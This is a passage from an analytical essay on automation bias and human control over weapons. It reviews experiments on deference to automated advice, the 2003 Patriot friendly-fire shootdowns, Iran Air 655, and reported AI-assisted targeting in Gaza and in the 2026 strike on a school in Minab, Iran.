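The aid also gave six false prompts, such as announcing that a gauge was in the red when it was not. Students obeyed 3.92 of these on average, although the correct reading was on the same screen. These errors of commission are automation bias in the strict sense. If every student had obeyed each false prompt with the same probability, about 65%, 8% would have obeyed all six, but 23% did. Some students probably checked very little, although six prompts are too few to prove this of any one person.

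The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when it was right 94% of the time. Those who thought it gave more bad instructions made fewer errors, but errors were more common among students who felt it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map. People can apparently hand over a job to a machine they consider only fairly good.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) wrote that the gap between the two groups should cause alarm about cockpit design. That is fair for the events the aid missed, but the students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for the others. The aid prevented more errors than it caused, though people using it now tended to fail when it did.

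Skitka then tested some remedies on 144 more students, who worked alone or in pairs. Adding a second crew member, telling students that they must verify every prompt, or adding the word "Verify" to each prompt did not significantly change either kind of error. Students who were taught about the two kinds of error obeyed an average of 2.59 of the six false prompts, compared with 3.84 after the normal training, but the teaching had no effect on missed events.

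The result for pairs is discouraging for armed forces that put two people at a console for safety, but it is not conclusive. The second student also had a sheet of multiplication problems to do, and 48 pairs are too few to rule out a small benefit. Even so, two people who rely on the same prompt do not provide independent checks.

Later experiments found several reasons why people obey a prompt that other information on the screen contradicts. Some never look at that information. Others look at it but discount it. Still others look at the right gauge without taking in what it shows, much as a driver can look straight at a cyclist and pull out anyway. A second radar would help only people who look at it and take in what they see.

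### Aircraft identification in nine countries

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied the question using a task closer to military work, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to judge each of ten more aircraft, which were partly hidden. An AI or a human analyst then usually offered an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and respondents could change their answers. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing.

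The researchers expected people with a little knowledge of AI to defer to it most, and their results roughly fit. In their model, people with the least background in AI switched to its advice 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% for people with somewhat more background and fell to 16% for those with the most. The sample was large enough to detect this pattern, but the model predicted individual answers poorly, so an armed force could not use a questionnaire like theirs to identify the operators likely to defer.

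The curve also measures deference rather than error, because it counts switches to right and wrong advice together. Most respondents could barely do the task on their own. They got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right on average, when guessing would get 2.5. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice from a system that has supposedly had "extensive testing".

### Cadets at West Point

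In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy did the same task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also young and had been to university. It calls the results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of the easier trials, compared with 9.0% for the civilians. These percentages are low partly because the total includes trials in which the AI was right, so nobody could make this error. In a model limited to trials with wrong advice, the rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians, so the cadets' rate was still less than half the civilians' rate.

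The cadets also paid more attention than the civilians to how well the adviser had been tested. Cadets switched answers in 8.5% of trials when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. The description made almost no difference to the civilians.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training may explain the difference, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. Timing could also explain it, since the civilians answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets in 2025. The cadets were also much better at the task, with 77% correct in practice against the civilians' 52%, and people who know the answer need advice less. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

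The experiment tested only errors of commission, as Kahn and colleagues note. Participants did not have to notice an aircraft that the AI had failed to flag, or stay alert for hours.

### A wrong assistant, with and without a time limit

Shaw and Nave report much higher rates of deference in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). They gave people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Asked the price of the ball, most people think of ten cents, but the answer is five.

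In the first experiment, 121 people worked on puzzles alone, while 238 could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others. Those with access consulted it on about half of the puzzles, and when it gave them a wrong answer, they used that answer 80% of the time.

That figure overstates the chatbot's influence, since many of these people would have fallen for the tempting answer anyway. People working alone got 46% of the puzzles right. People with access to the chatbot got 71% right when it was accurate and 32% when it was faulty. The wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points across everyone who had access, and probably by about twice that among the half who consulted it. People with access were also more confident in their answers than people who worked alone, even though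 the chatbot was wrong about half the time.

The second experiment, with 485 people, gave some of them 30 seconds per puzzle and the rest as long as they wanted. Shaw and Nave report that people who consulted a faulty chatbot followed it 74.6% of the time without the limit and 72.3% with it, which is not a reliable difference. The odds of following it rather than overriding it were about 2.9 to 1 without the limit and 2.6 to 1 with it. These figures don't support Gupta's claim that the limit "roughly tripled the odds" of following a faulty AI.

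The thirty-second limit did make people worse at the puzzles. On a puzzle without the chatbot, 33% of the hurried group got the right answer, against 47% of the others. Time pressure and deference to a machine are therefore separate problems, at least at this pace, and giving operators more time may not make them defer less. Thirty seconds is much longer than a gun's nine, however, so this may not hold at that speed.

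In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each right answer and learned immediately whether each answer was right. These participants overrode the faulty chatbot 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. The improvement is large for such small rewards, but even this group followed the wrong answer more often than not. The design doesn't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback.

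Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender" and regard it as broader than automation bias, because people stop reasoning altogether. Their results show that people adopted the chatbot's answers, but are weaker evidence that people stopped reasoning. Some may have weighed the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing.

### People who reject good advice

Not everyone defers to automation. Some of Douer and Meyer's student inspectors too often overruled a system that was better than they were, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion.

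Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of the easier trials and civilians in 45.1%, far more often than either group accepted wrong advice. The rejection rate may be inflated. The researchers say they counted trials in which the AI contradicted the respondent's first answer, but their total for the cadets is 516 trials. Four of the nine versions of the task involved AI advice, so 236 cadets with five easier trials each would have had about 524 trials with AI advice, whether or not the AI agreed with them. If the total includes trials in which the AI agreed, a cadet who was right from the start and kept the same answer would be counted as rejecting good advice, and real aversion to AI advice would be much rarer than reported.

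False alarms are a better-established reason for distrust, and they can outnumber real alarms when targets are rare. Suppose a ship's computer flags 99% of missiles and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. If one object in 1,000 is a missile, then out of 100,000 objects the computer flags 99 of the 100 missiles and 999 harmless objects. Only 9% of its alarms are real, although it classifies 99% of objects correctly. A crew that learns to ignore the alarms will be right ten times out of eleven, but it will also ignore the alarms for real missiles.

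So the same person may trust one machine too much and another too little, and a week of failures may turn trust into suspicion. Experience does not reliably prevent either error. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong suggestions from software made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms, though the least experienced followed the software most. Mosier and colleagues found that experienced pilots were more likely than others to miss events that the automation had not flagged. This is consistent with complacency, since they had spent years using equipment that nearly always worked.

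### What carries over to weapon crews

The decline in attention probably carries over best to weapon crews. Mackworth studied military personnel because of a military problem, and other researchers have since found the same decline in many tasks. A crew watching an empty sky for hours has much the same job as his volunteers, and rank or motivation is unlikely to eliminate the effect. Shorter watches are a known remedy if there are enough people to cover them.

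Complacency should also affect weapon crews when they have other work, as they usually do. The Uber operator is a closer comparison than a Tesla owner, because she was paid to watch the machine. But she was alone in the car, so nobody could notice that she was using her phone. A warship has officers who walk about and could notice a distracted operator, and the crew's own lives may depend on the gun. Complacency is a greater danger when an airliner strays towards the ship after many quiet days than when the ship is under missile attack.

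The rate of automation bias in one setting is a poor guide to the rate in another. People followed wrong advice in about 8% of trials at West Point and about 75% in one of the Wharton experiments. The tasks differed, and the Wharton figure covers only people who had chosen to ask for help. Neither figure can be used as the rate for a Patriot battery or a targeting cell. To learn its own rate, an armed force would have to plant errors in the advice its operators receive and count how often they follow it.

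The penalties for wrongly ignoring a prompt also differ, since a student lost a point and a sailor may lose the ship. A sailor can rationally fire at an object that is probably harmless if holding fire carries a small chance of 200 deaths on board. An observer who sees only that the operator obeyed the computer could mistake this for automation bias. But an operator who has weighed the risks would hold fire if the second radar clearly showed an airliner, while one who defers to the computer would still fire.

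Which failure matters most also depends on the weapon's mode. Approval mode protects strangers when the operator is drowsy or distracted, because the weapon doesn't fire without a response, but it doesn't protect them from an alert operator with automation bias, who trusts the weapon's recommendation and approves it.

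## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and other air defence cases

Wartime accidents offer more direct evidence about weapon crews than experiments with students and cadets, because official inquiries have reconstructed what a few air defence crews saw and did. The most useful cases involve Patriot, a US Army missile system whose crews shot down two friendly jets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

### How a Patriot battery works

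A Patriot battery has a radar, launchers and a van in which two soldiers conduct engagements. When the radar detects an object, the computer classifies it as, for example, an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile. An anti-radiation missile homes in on radar transmissions, so its likely target is the battery itself. The computer bases the classification on how the object is flying and on other signs, including whether it answers an electronic "friend or foe" query with the right code, as the transponder on an allied aircraft should.

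*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two modes for the Patriot system. In semi-automatic mode the crew must approve an engagement, while in automatic mode the system goes ahead unless the crew vetoes it. The crew can abort a missile in flight. In either mode, the Army expects the crew to apply the rules of engagement and to add information the computer lacks, such as where friendly aircraft are flying. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had by then worked on air and missile defence for more than 35 years.

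Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are more likely. Hawley called its software "brittle", meaning it handled unusual or ambiguous situations unreliably, and the Army at first told units not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, however, crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrived too fast for people to manage each engagement. The Army was pleased with the results and kept relying on automatic mode while it reduced the training and experience of its crews.

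### The British Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. As it began its descent, its flight path met the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The Patriot crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them, sent a friend-or-foe query and got no reply. They launched a missile, which killed both men on board the Tornado.

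The fullest public account is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF's inquiry. The inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder and statements from British and American witnesses. It found several points before the launch when someone could have changed the outcome.

| Stage | What went wrong | What people could have done |
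|---|---|---|
| Programming | The criteria were broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world | Narrow them to the threat from Iraq |
| Deployment | The battery's communications equipment was still in transit, and one set of friend-or-foe codes was not loaded | Get the equipment and codes to the battery first |
| Planning | The return route took no account of where the Patriot batteries were | Choose another route |
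| Flight | The Tornado's transponder had a fault that the cockpit did not show | Test the transponder by radio after take-off |
| Launch | The crew trusted the symbol and fired | Wait, or seek more information by radio |

The crew made only the last of these choices. The inquiry thought that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if they had waited, because its flight path was changing. But waiting could have killed them if the symbol was right, and the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had not focused on recognising false alarms.

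According to the inquiry, the crew had about one minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's work on human factors, gives a figure of less than ten seconds. That figure comes from a discussion of ballistic missiles, and the computer had not classified the Tornado as one, so the inquiry's figure seems more reliable. The two figures may also measure different intervals.

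The mode is also in some doubt. The Ministry of Defence wrote that the crew launched the missile, which suggests approval mode. Hawley blamed both shootdowns on the Army's reliance on automatic mode but did not describe the switch settings in that van. The inquiry listed "autonomous" operation among the causes, meaning that the battery was working apart from its battalion headquarters, not that the weapon chose its own targets. The battery could reach the headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

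According to the inquiry, the crew had the authority to hold fire, a working console and probably enough time. Nothing suggests that they were inattentive. But they lacked independent evidence and did not understand how the computer tended to go wrong. The computer had already counted the missing reply to the friend-or-foe query as a sign of a hostile missile, so the query gave the crew no separate check. They therefore had a real choice but almost no grounds for choosing differently from the computer. That is close to effective autonomy, although they could still have saved the aircraft by delaying.

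US Central Command, which ran the war, also investigated and found that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement and had not been negligent, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). If so, better discipline would not have saved the Tornado, because the crew were doing what the Army expected of them.

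### The US Navy F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. Some units began keeping their launchers on standby, so that a battery could stay in automatic mode without being able to fire. On 2 April, according to CBS News, a Navy F/A-18 went down near Karbala, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

Hawley describes how this happened under the new arrangement. Electromagnetic interference caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director, the officer running the engagement from the battalion's command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which he either did not know or forgot, and the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor's own seeker looked for a ballistic missile near the end of its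 flight and found White's jet instead.

According to *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004), Central Command concluded that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. In Hawley's version, the track on the screen was false from the start and the jet happened to be nearby. In both versions, the people involved believed that a missile was coming, and neither the second battery nor the command centre corrected the mistake.

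The shootdown might still have been prevented if someone at a battery had told the director what his order would do, or if someone had aborted the missile after launch. An Army board thought there was enough evidence after the launch to abort, and recommended that a general formally reprimand the director. Hawley considered the board's judgment hindsight and the reprimand unwarranted. The public record does not establish how many seconds anyone had to act.

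An automatic battery with its launchers on standby works much like one in approval mode, since it cannot fire until somebody acts. The director's order in effect approved the shot, but he did not know that. The records would include a human command shortly before the shot, although no human had decided to shoot. If Hawley is right about the order, this is the stronger of the two cases for the claim that a person can be formally in control without choosing what the weapon attacks. The case is also unusual because a Patriot in automatic mode is openly a supervised autonomous weapon, and the approval step that failed was one that units had improvised about a week earlier.

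### Hawley's diagnosis

In 2004 the head of Army air defence, Major General Michael Vane, asked Hawley's laboratory how operators could be vigilant at the right moment in a job that was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team spent months reading the inquiries, interviewing people and watching crews train. Its report did not put most of the blame on the crews.

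The team traced the trouble to what it called undisciplined automation. Engineers had automated whatever they could and left the rest to the operators, without checking whether people could do it. Over 25 years, upgrades had changed the operators' job from controlling engagements to monitoring a computer, but the Army still trained them for the old job. They practised set procedures rather than judging doubtful tracks. Hawley adds that operational tests had already revealed the software's tendency to misclassify objects, but that operator training never covered it.

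The team also found that crews had learned to trust the system without question, an automation bias it attributed largely to Army culture. Hawley concluded that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", which is nearly the same idea as effective autonomy. He wrote that officials could claim to meet the requirement for "positive human control" with little more than "a warm body" at the console.

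The evidence for this diagnosis varies in strength. The RAF inquiry independently confirmed the criticism of training for the Tornado crew. So did the Defense Science Board (2005), which described Patriot's operating protocol as "largely automatic" and found that operators had been trained to trust the software. The Army's own boards reportedly went further, calling Patriot too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard. Their reports are classified, however, and the quotations from them come from Hawley, as do the details of the director's order.

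Hawley says he warned the Army in a 1992 paper, and that a member of the investigating team later told him it "predicted everything". He didn't publish a version until 2005, so outsiders cannot easily check how specific the original warning was. His claim that the crews only did what the Army had trained them to do may also need qualifying, because *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* says that soldiers in the F/A-18 case had broken standard launch procedures. That article is weak evidence, since it is a rewritten copy of a news report, and it gives no details.

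The Defense Science Board emphasised how rarely anything in the sky was hostile, which no crew could have changed. During the 30 days of fighting, Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, eight successfully and one probably so, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, crews would have seen about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. The Board concluded that the automatic protocol suited heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to this war. It also found that the encrypted friend-or-foe system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises.

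### What the Army changed

Immediately after the second shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley thought this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anybody can get permission. No more ballistic missiles came, so nobody found out what harm the rule would have done. Similar restrictions were still in force when he wrote in 2017.

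The Army later replaced the improvised standby arrangement with a software setting called Weapon Safe. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) explains that the setting requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement. This prevents the mistaken order from causing another shootdown, because making a launcher ready is no longer enough to fire it. The setting would have done less to protect the Tornado, since a crew that believes the symbol on its display will consent to the engagement.

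The Army also added people to the chain of decisions, included incidents like those of 2003 in training, and taught crews how to question the computer's classifications. Hawley thought the most important change was the Army's acceptance that the system is not always right. Most of the rest disappointed him. Training had not become much longer, and personnel rules still moved soldiers on before they became proficient. Units could get extra training equipment, but the Army did not adopt the teaching method his team had designed for it. Some frustration is to be expected, since he was judging how the Army had handled his own recommendations.

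The Army's tests suggest that he was right to worry. In a 2006 test of new Patriot software, shootdowns of simulated friendly aircraft were, in his words, "still all-too-frequent". After a later test, the Pentagon's director of operational testing said Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. In 2017 Hawley wrote that similar incidents still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the test script.

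Giving crews more control also carries risks. In *Trust in the Machine*, a paper written at the US Naval War College, Navy commander Montgomery (2019) imagines a destroyer whose captain has set its weapons to wait for approval. Supersonic missiles appear less than five seconds from impact, and the ship is lost before the crew can respond effectively. Montgomery argued that policy-makers overestimate both the time sailors will have and the quality of human judgment. Hawley agreed with part of this argument. He thought that a mass missile attack could overwhelm crews who insisted on supervising every engagement, and that distrusting the automation could be as dangerous as trusting it too much.

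### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which carried the highly automated Aegis combat system, shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The case often appears alongside the Patriot shootdowns, but the relationship between crew and machine was almost the opposite of that in the Patriot cases.

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems, reconstruct the USS Vincennes's 1988 shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655 from the Pentagon's investigation and later accounts. A year earlier, the captain of an American frigate, USS Stark, had held fire against an Iraqi aircraft, which then hit the ship and killed 37 sailors. The Navy responded by giving captains more freedom to shoot first. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Flight 655 took off from an airport that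 military aircraft also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. They sent warnings and got no answer, probably because the pilot was not listening on those channels.

The airliner appeared on the radar at 10:47, and the captain decided to fire at 10:51. In between, his crew told him that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although Aegis showed it climbing. An officer responsible for air defence could have checked the display, but did not.

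The system may have contributed to this mistake. Aegis had changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131, and the old number then went to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. Anyone who looked up 4474 would have found an aircraft that really was descending. The captain did not know about the change. The Pentagon found that Aegis had performed as designed, and that it could not identify aircraft types and left that to human judgment. But a design can work as intended and still mislead people, and the Navy later redesigned parts of the display to remove obvious sources of error.

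This was not effective autonomy, because the machine's output did not settle what the ship would attack and the captain still had real influence. People decided that the aircraft was an F-14, and they believed it was descending while the screen showed it climbing. More deference to the machine would have helped on that point. Still, the case is better described as human error with a misleading display than as human error with a perfectly good machine.

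The case of the frigate USS Sides supports this reading. The ship was nearby and received the same radar data over a link, although it did not have Aegis. Its captain concluded that the aircraft wasn't behaving like a warplane and did not fire. The comparison is imperfect because he was under less pressure than a captain in a gunfight. Still, two captains with the same data reached different conclusions, which suggests that the outcome depended heavily on the person deciding. In the F/A-18 case, by contrast, two batteries and a command centre all made the same mistake, so a different operator might have changed very little.

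### Twenty-eight air defence systems

To find out whether these accidents reflected a wider pattern, Bode and Watts compiled a catalogue of 28 air defence systems used by at least 60 states. It includes 11 short-range systems, such as Phalanx, 11 that defend larger areas, such as Patriot, and six that intercept ballistic missiles. They chose systems from the leading developers and from every decade since the 1970s. They also chose some that campaigners had called unproblematic and some that had shot down airliners.

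For each system, they recorded the automated functions and how upgrades had changed them. They could not observe crews at work, so they used two indirect measures of human control: the time from detecting a target to engaging it in automatic mode, and the number of targets the system could track and engage at once. Five of the short-range systems had reported response times of around six seconds. For the Russian S-400, the estimates were nine to ten seconds and up to 36 targets.

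Bode and Watts found that automation had generally advanced through successive upgrades, and that operators had moved from active control to supervision. The task left to operators was small but extremely difficult. They had seconds to notice a rare mistake by a complicated machine, and they did little of the work that would have helped them understand the situation. Bode and Watts concluded that in some situations human control had become "effectively meaningless". They also argued that, through decades of such practice, governments had quietly come to accept this as normal while diplomats were still debating what meaningful human control should require.

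The catalogue supports part of this. If a system engages six seconds after detection, its supervisor can't investigate much, and training won't change that. But the figures describe what a machine can do in its fastest mode. They do not show how often crews use that mode or whether a supervisor has ever stopped a wrong shot. Many of the figures came from manufacturers, who have a reason to advertise speed. Bode and Watts acknowledge that the sources are uneven and the rules of engagement mostly secret, and call their entries indicative rather than definite. The catalogue is therefore better evidence of faster, more automated machines than of operators losing influence.

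Bode and Watts base their argument about operators mainly on accidents, some of which support it better than others. The Patriot cases fit best, though part of that evidence comes from Hawley and so does not independently confirm his diagnosis. The Vincennes case fits less well, because the crew overlooked correct information. Bode and Watts note that some people attribute it to too little trust in the machine, but they themselves attribute it to the complexity of human-machine interaction. That description is fair, but broad enough to cover both a crew that accepts a computer's error and one that disbelieves its correct output, and only the first has let the machine choose the target.

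Two more of their cases are the airliners MH17 and PS752. A Buk missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014, killing 298 people. In 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men for their part in bringing the launcher there, but did not establish who had fired it or why. The people who brought a powerful weapon under a busy air route clearly played a decisive role, but nobody can say whether the crew deferred to a computer without knowing what they saw.

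A Tor-M1 system hit Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 over Tehran on 8 January 2020. Iran's civil aviation authority reported that the crew had failed to realign the radar properly after moving the unit, and that the operator had fired without the required permission after failing to reach his superiors. Iran had an interest in blaming a few soldiers, but if its account is accurate, the broken link to headquarters, which resembles the Tornado case, increased the operator's influence over the shot instead of reducing it.

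### The errors that crews caught

All these cases are known because an aircraft was destroyed. Nobody convenes a board of inquiry when an operator realises that a supposed missile is an aircraft and holds fire. Hawley mentions reports of close calls in 1991, but they are anecdotes and don't show how often close calls happened.

This makes it impossible to work out how much influence Patriot crews had in 2003. If the computers wrongly classified only the two aircraft that crews shot down, the crews caught none of the errors. If the computers made 40 such errors, the crews or their commanders may have prevented 38 shootdowns, or 95%. The public record would look the same in either case. The nine intercepted missiles do not help either, because a crew that approved every engagement would also have intercepted them.

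Investigators can learn little from a shootdown until they have reconstructed what the crew saw. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea, and both aviators ejected safely. The first official statement, quoted in Fabey's *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*, called it an apparent case of friendly fire. That description would fit whether the crew believed a wrong symbol on its display or ignored a correct one.

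The Patriot cases show that trained soldiers with the formal power to stop a weapon can fail to affect what it attacks, even when they are neither lazy nor disobedient. How common this is can't be determined from these cases. The Army's later tests could have measured it, much as planted errors can, but Hawley doesn't say how many errors the crews caught or missed.

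## Targets recommended by software in Gaza and Iran

Patriot's computer classifies an object and, in automatic mode, also launches the missile. A decision-support system only proposes or ranks targets. A person decides on each strike, and other people carry it out with ordinary bombs and missiles. Israel and the United States have reportedly used such software to find thousands of targets, which raises the question of how much the person's decision still contributes.

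Software that recommends targets is the hardest case for definitions of autonomous weapons. Under the Pentagon's definition, an autonomous weapon must both select and engage targets. A program that only selects targets doesn't meet that definition, and neither does a cruise missile that only flies to the coordinates of a building. But if the program picks the building and an officer approves it without checking, the program and the missile together do what an autonomous weapon does.

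UNIDIR noticed this gap in 2016, warning that the common definition might be insufficient if software became "intimately involved in targeting advice, selection and strike planning before launch". UNIDIR was studying accidents and worried that the definition would miss some of the ways such systems could fail. The CSIS proposal to count targeting software as a weapon system in its own right would close the gap, but somebody would still have to decide what counts as part of the weapon. Few people would call a database a weapon, though a strike can go wrong because of one outdated entry in it.

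### From a database entry to a missile

American officers call the whole process the kill chain. It has traditionally involved intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeteers, lawyers, commanders and launch crews, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times. In simplified form, it has seven steps, and the check at each can become a formality.

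| Step | What happens | How the check can become a formality |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Analysts record what a place is | Nobody revisits an old entry |
| Nomination | Staff or software propose targets from the data | Reviewers see the label but not the evidence for it |
| Ranking | Staff or software put the proposals in order | Commanders see only the top of the list |
| Vetting | Analysts re-examine the intelligence | Staff skip it to save time |
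| Legal review | A lawyer judges whether the strike would be lawful | The lawyer's facts come from the same entry |
| Approval | A commander decides whether to strike | The commander approves a long list at once |
| Release | A crew launches the weapon | The crew sees only coordinates |

A chain with this many people in it would be safe if they used separate evidence. If five reviewers each independently caught 80% of wrong targets, only about one wrong target in 3,000 would get past all of them. But if all five rely on the same incorrect database entry, neither they nor a sixth reviewer who reads it will catch the error.

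An essay in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, describes a less obvious problem with software that ranks targets. In this "triage trap", the software determines which options a commander sees. A commander who refuses a bad target on the list still cannot choose a better one that the software left off.

The arrangement is formally approval mode, so the danger is that approvers say yes without judging the target, because they trust the software or because someone has told them to hurry.

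### Lavender

In April 2024 two Israeli publications, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that the Israeli military had been using a program called Lavender to identify targets for assassination in Gaza (Fortune, 2024). The journalist Yuval Abraham based the story on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who, according to the article, had all served in the war and been directly involved in using AI to generate targets (reprinted by Progressive Hub). The list reportedly included up to 37,000 Palestinians (Democracy Now!, interview with Abraham).

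The most serious allegations are that people approved targets on the list with little checking. According to a passage excerpted by Longreads (2024), early in the war the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt the list, without requiring them to check thoroughly why the program had chosen someone or to examine the raw intelligence. One officer, who said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp", reported normally spending about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, to make sure that the target was male. According to *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026), the program reportedly made errors as much as 10% of the time.

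If these claims are true, the check could catch a mistake only when the program had marked a woman. A man marked by mistake would pass, however carefully the officer used the 20 seconds. An error rate of 10% in a list of 37,000 would mean 3,700 people marked by mistake. This is not an estimate of wrongful deaths, because people on the list were not necessarily attacked and 10% is an upper figure.

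A Phalanx crew's time depends on the speed of the missile, but an army that wants to bomb a suspected militant can usually decide how long an analyst spends on the file. If Israeli analysts spent 20 seconds, that haste was largely the army's choice.

The Israeli military disputed the story. It said it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives", according to IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets*. The military described its software as information management tools that help analysts. It said that under its rules "analysts must conduct independent examinations" to verify targets, according to an article excerpted in the AI Incident Database. But in November 2023 the military had acknowledged using "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace".

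Both sides therefore agree that the Israeli military used software to produce targets quickly. The 20-second reviews, the error rate and the rubber-stamping remain allegations. The testimony of six officers with first-hand experience is substantial evidence, but the officers are anonymous, all spoke to the same journalist, and the 20-second figure comes from one officer describing his or her own habit. Nobody has published logs that would show how typical it was.

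Some of the dispute may arise because the military cited its rules, which set the analysts' ordered role, while the officer with the 20 seconds described a performed role. Both could be accurate. But the two sides' accounts of the orders conflict, because according to the article the army itself excused officers from examining the raw data. If that is correct, these officers were in much the same position as the sentry-gun unit with orders to press whenever the light came on.

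### Maven on the first day of the Iran war

When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, the American military used the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. According to the Los Angeles Times, Maven combines more than 150 kinds of data and lets staff run an operation from targeting to command. In past conflicts, staff had spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets, including how each fitted the aims of the operation. With Maven, much of that work took several minutes. According to War on the Rocks, Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, ran inside the system.

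*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, published by The Decoder, reports that the software suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The two first-day figures can't be combined into an approval rate, because both are round and they come from different reports. A rate near 100% would be a reason to suspect that commanders were approving the software's suggestions without properly reviewing them.

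War on the Rocks divides a day by 1,000 strikes and gets about 86 seconds per targeting decision. Like the weekly total for Ukraine's Avengers platform, this average is weak evidence of how long anyone considered each target, especially because staff prepare the targets for the opening of a war in advance. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign as head of US Central Command, said that humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*. His statement is probably true as a description of the kill chain's formal structure, but it doesn't show how carefully they used that authority.

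### The school in Minab

On that first day, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard navy compound. Satellite images showed a single compound in 2013, but by 2016 they showed a fence and a separate entrance for the school, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. By 2018 they also showed a soccer pitch and play markings.

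Sources give different death tolls. The most detailed count comes from Minab's general prosecutor. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) lists the prosecutor's figures in full: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and the unborn child of a teacher. Of the pupils on the list, 73 were boys, although many reports call the school a girls' school.

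| Who gave the figure | Deaths | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Minab's prosecutor, April 2026 | 156 | 120 pupils |
| Amnesty International | 156 | 120 |
| Bloomberg | More than 150 | At least 123 |
| Iranian authorities, to the *New York Times* | At least 175 | Not stated |
| Iranian state media | At least 182 | At least 168 |

Iran is a party to the war, but the prosecutor's total is lower than other official Iranian figures and close to Bloomberg's, which makes it more credible.

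The Pentagon began a full investigation in March. It had not released the findings by 26 November, according to O'Connor, so what outsiders know comes mainly from anonymous officials. They told Bloomberg that the strike resulted from small decisions that added up. In 2019 an analyst had noticed that the site was changing, but recorded this in a tool that was not connected to the main targeting database. Central Command officers then created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to the preliminary findings cited in Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026).

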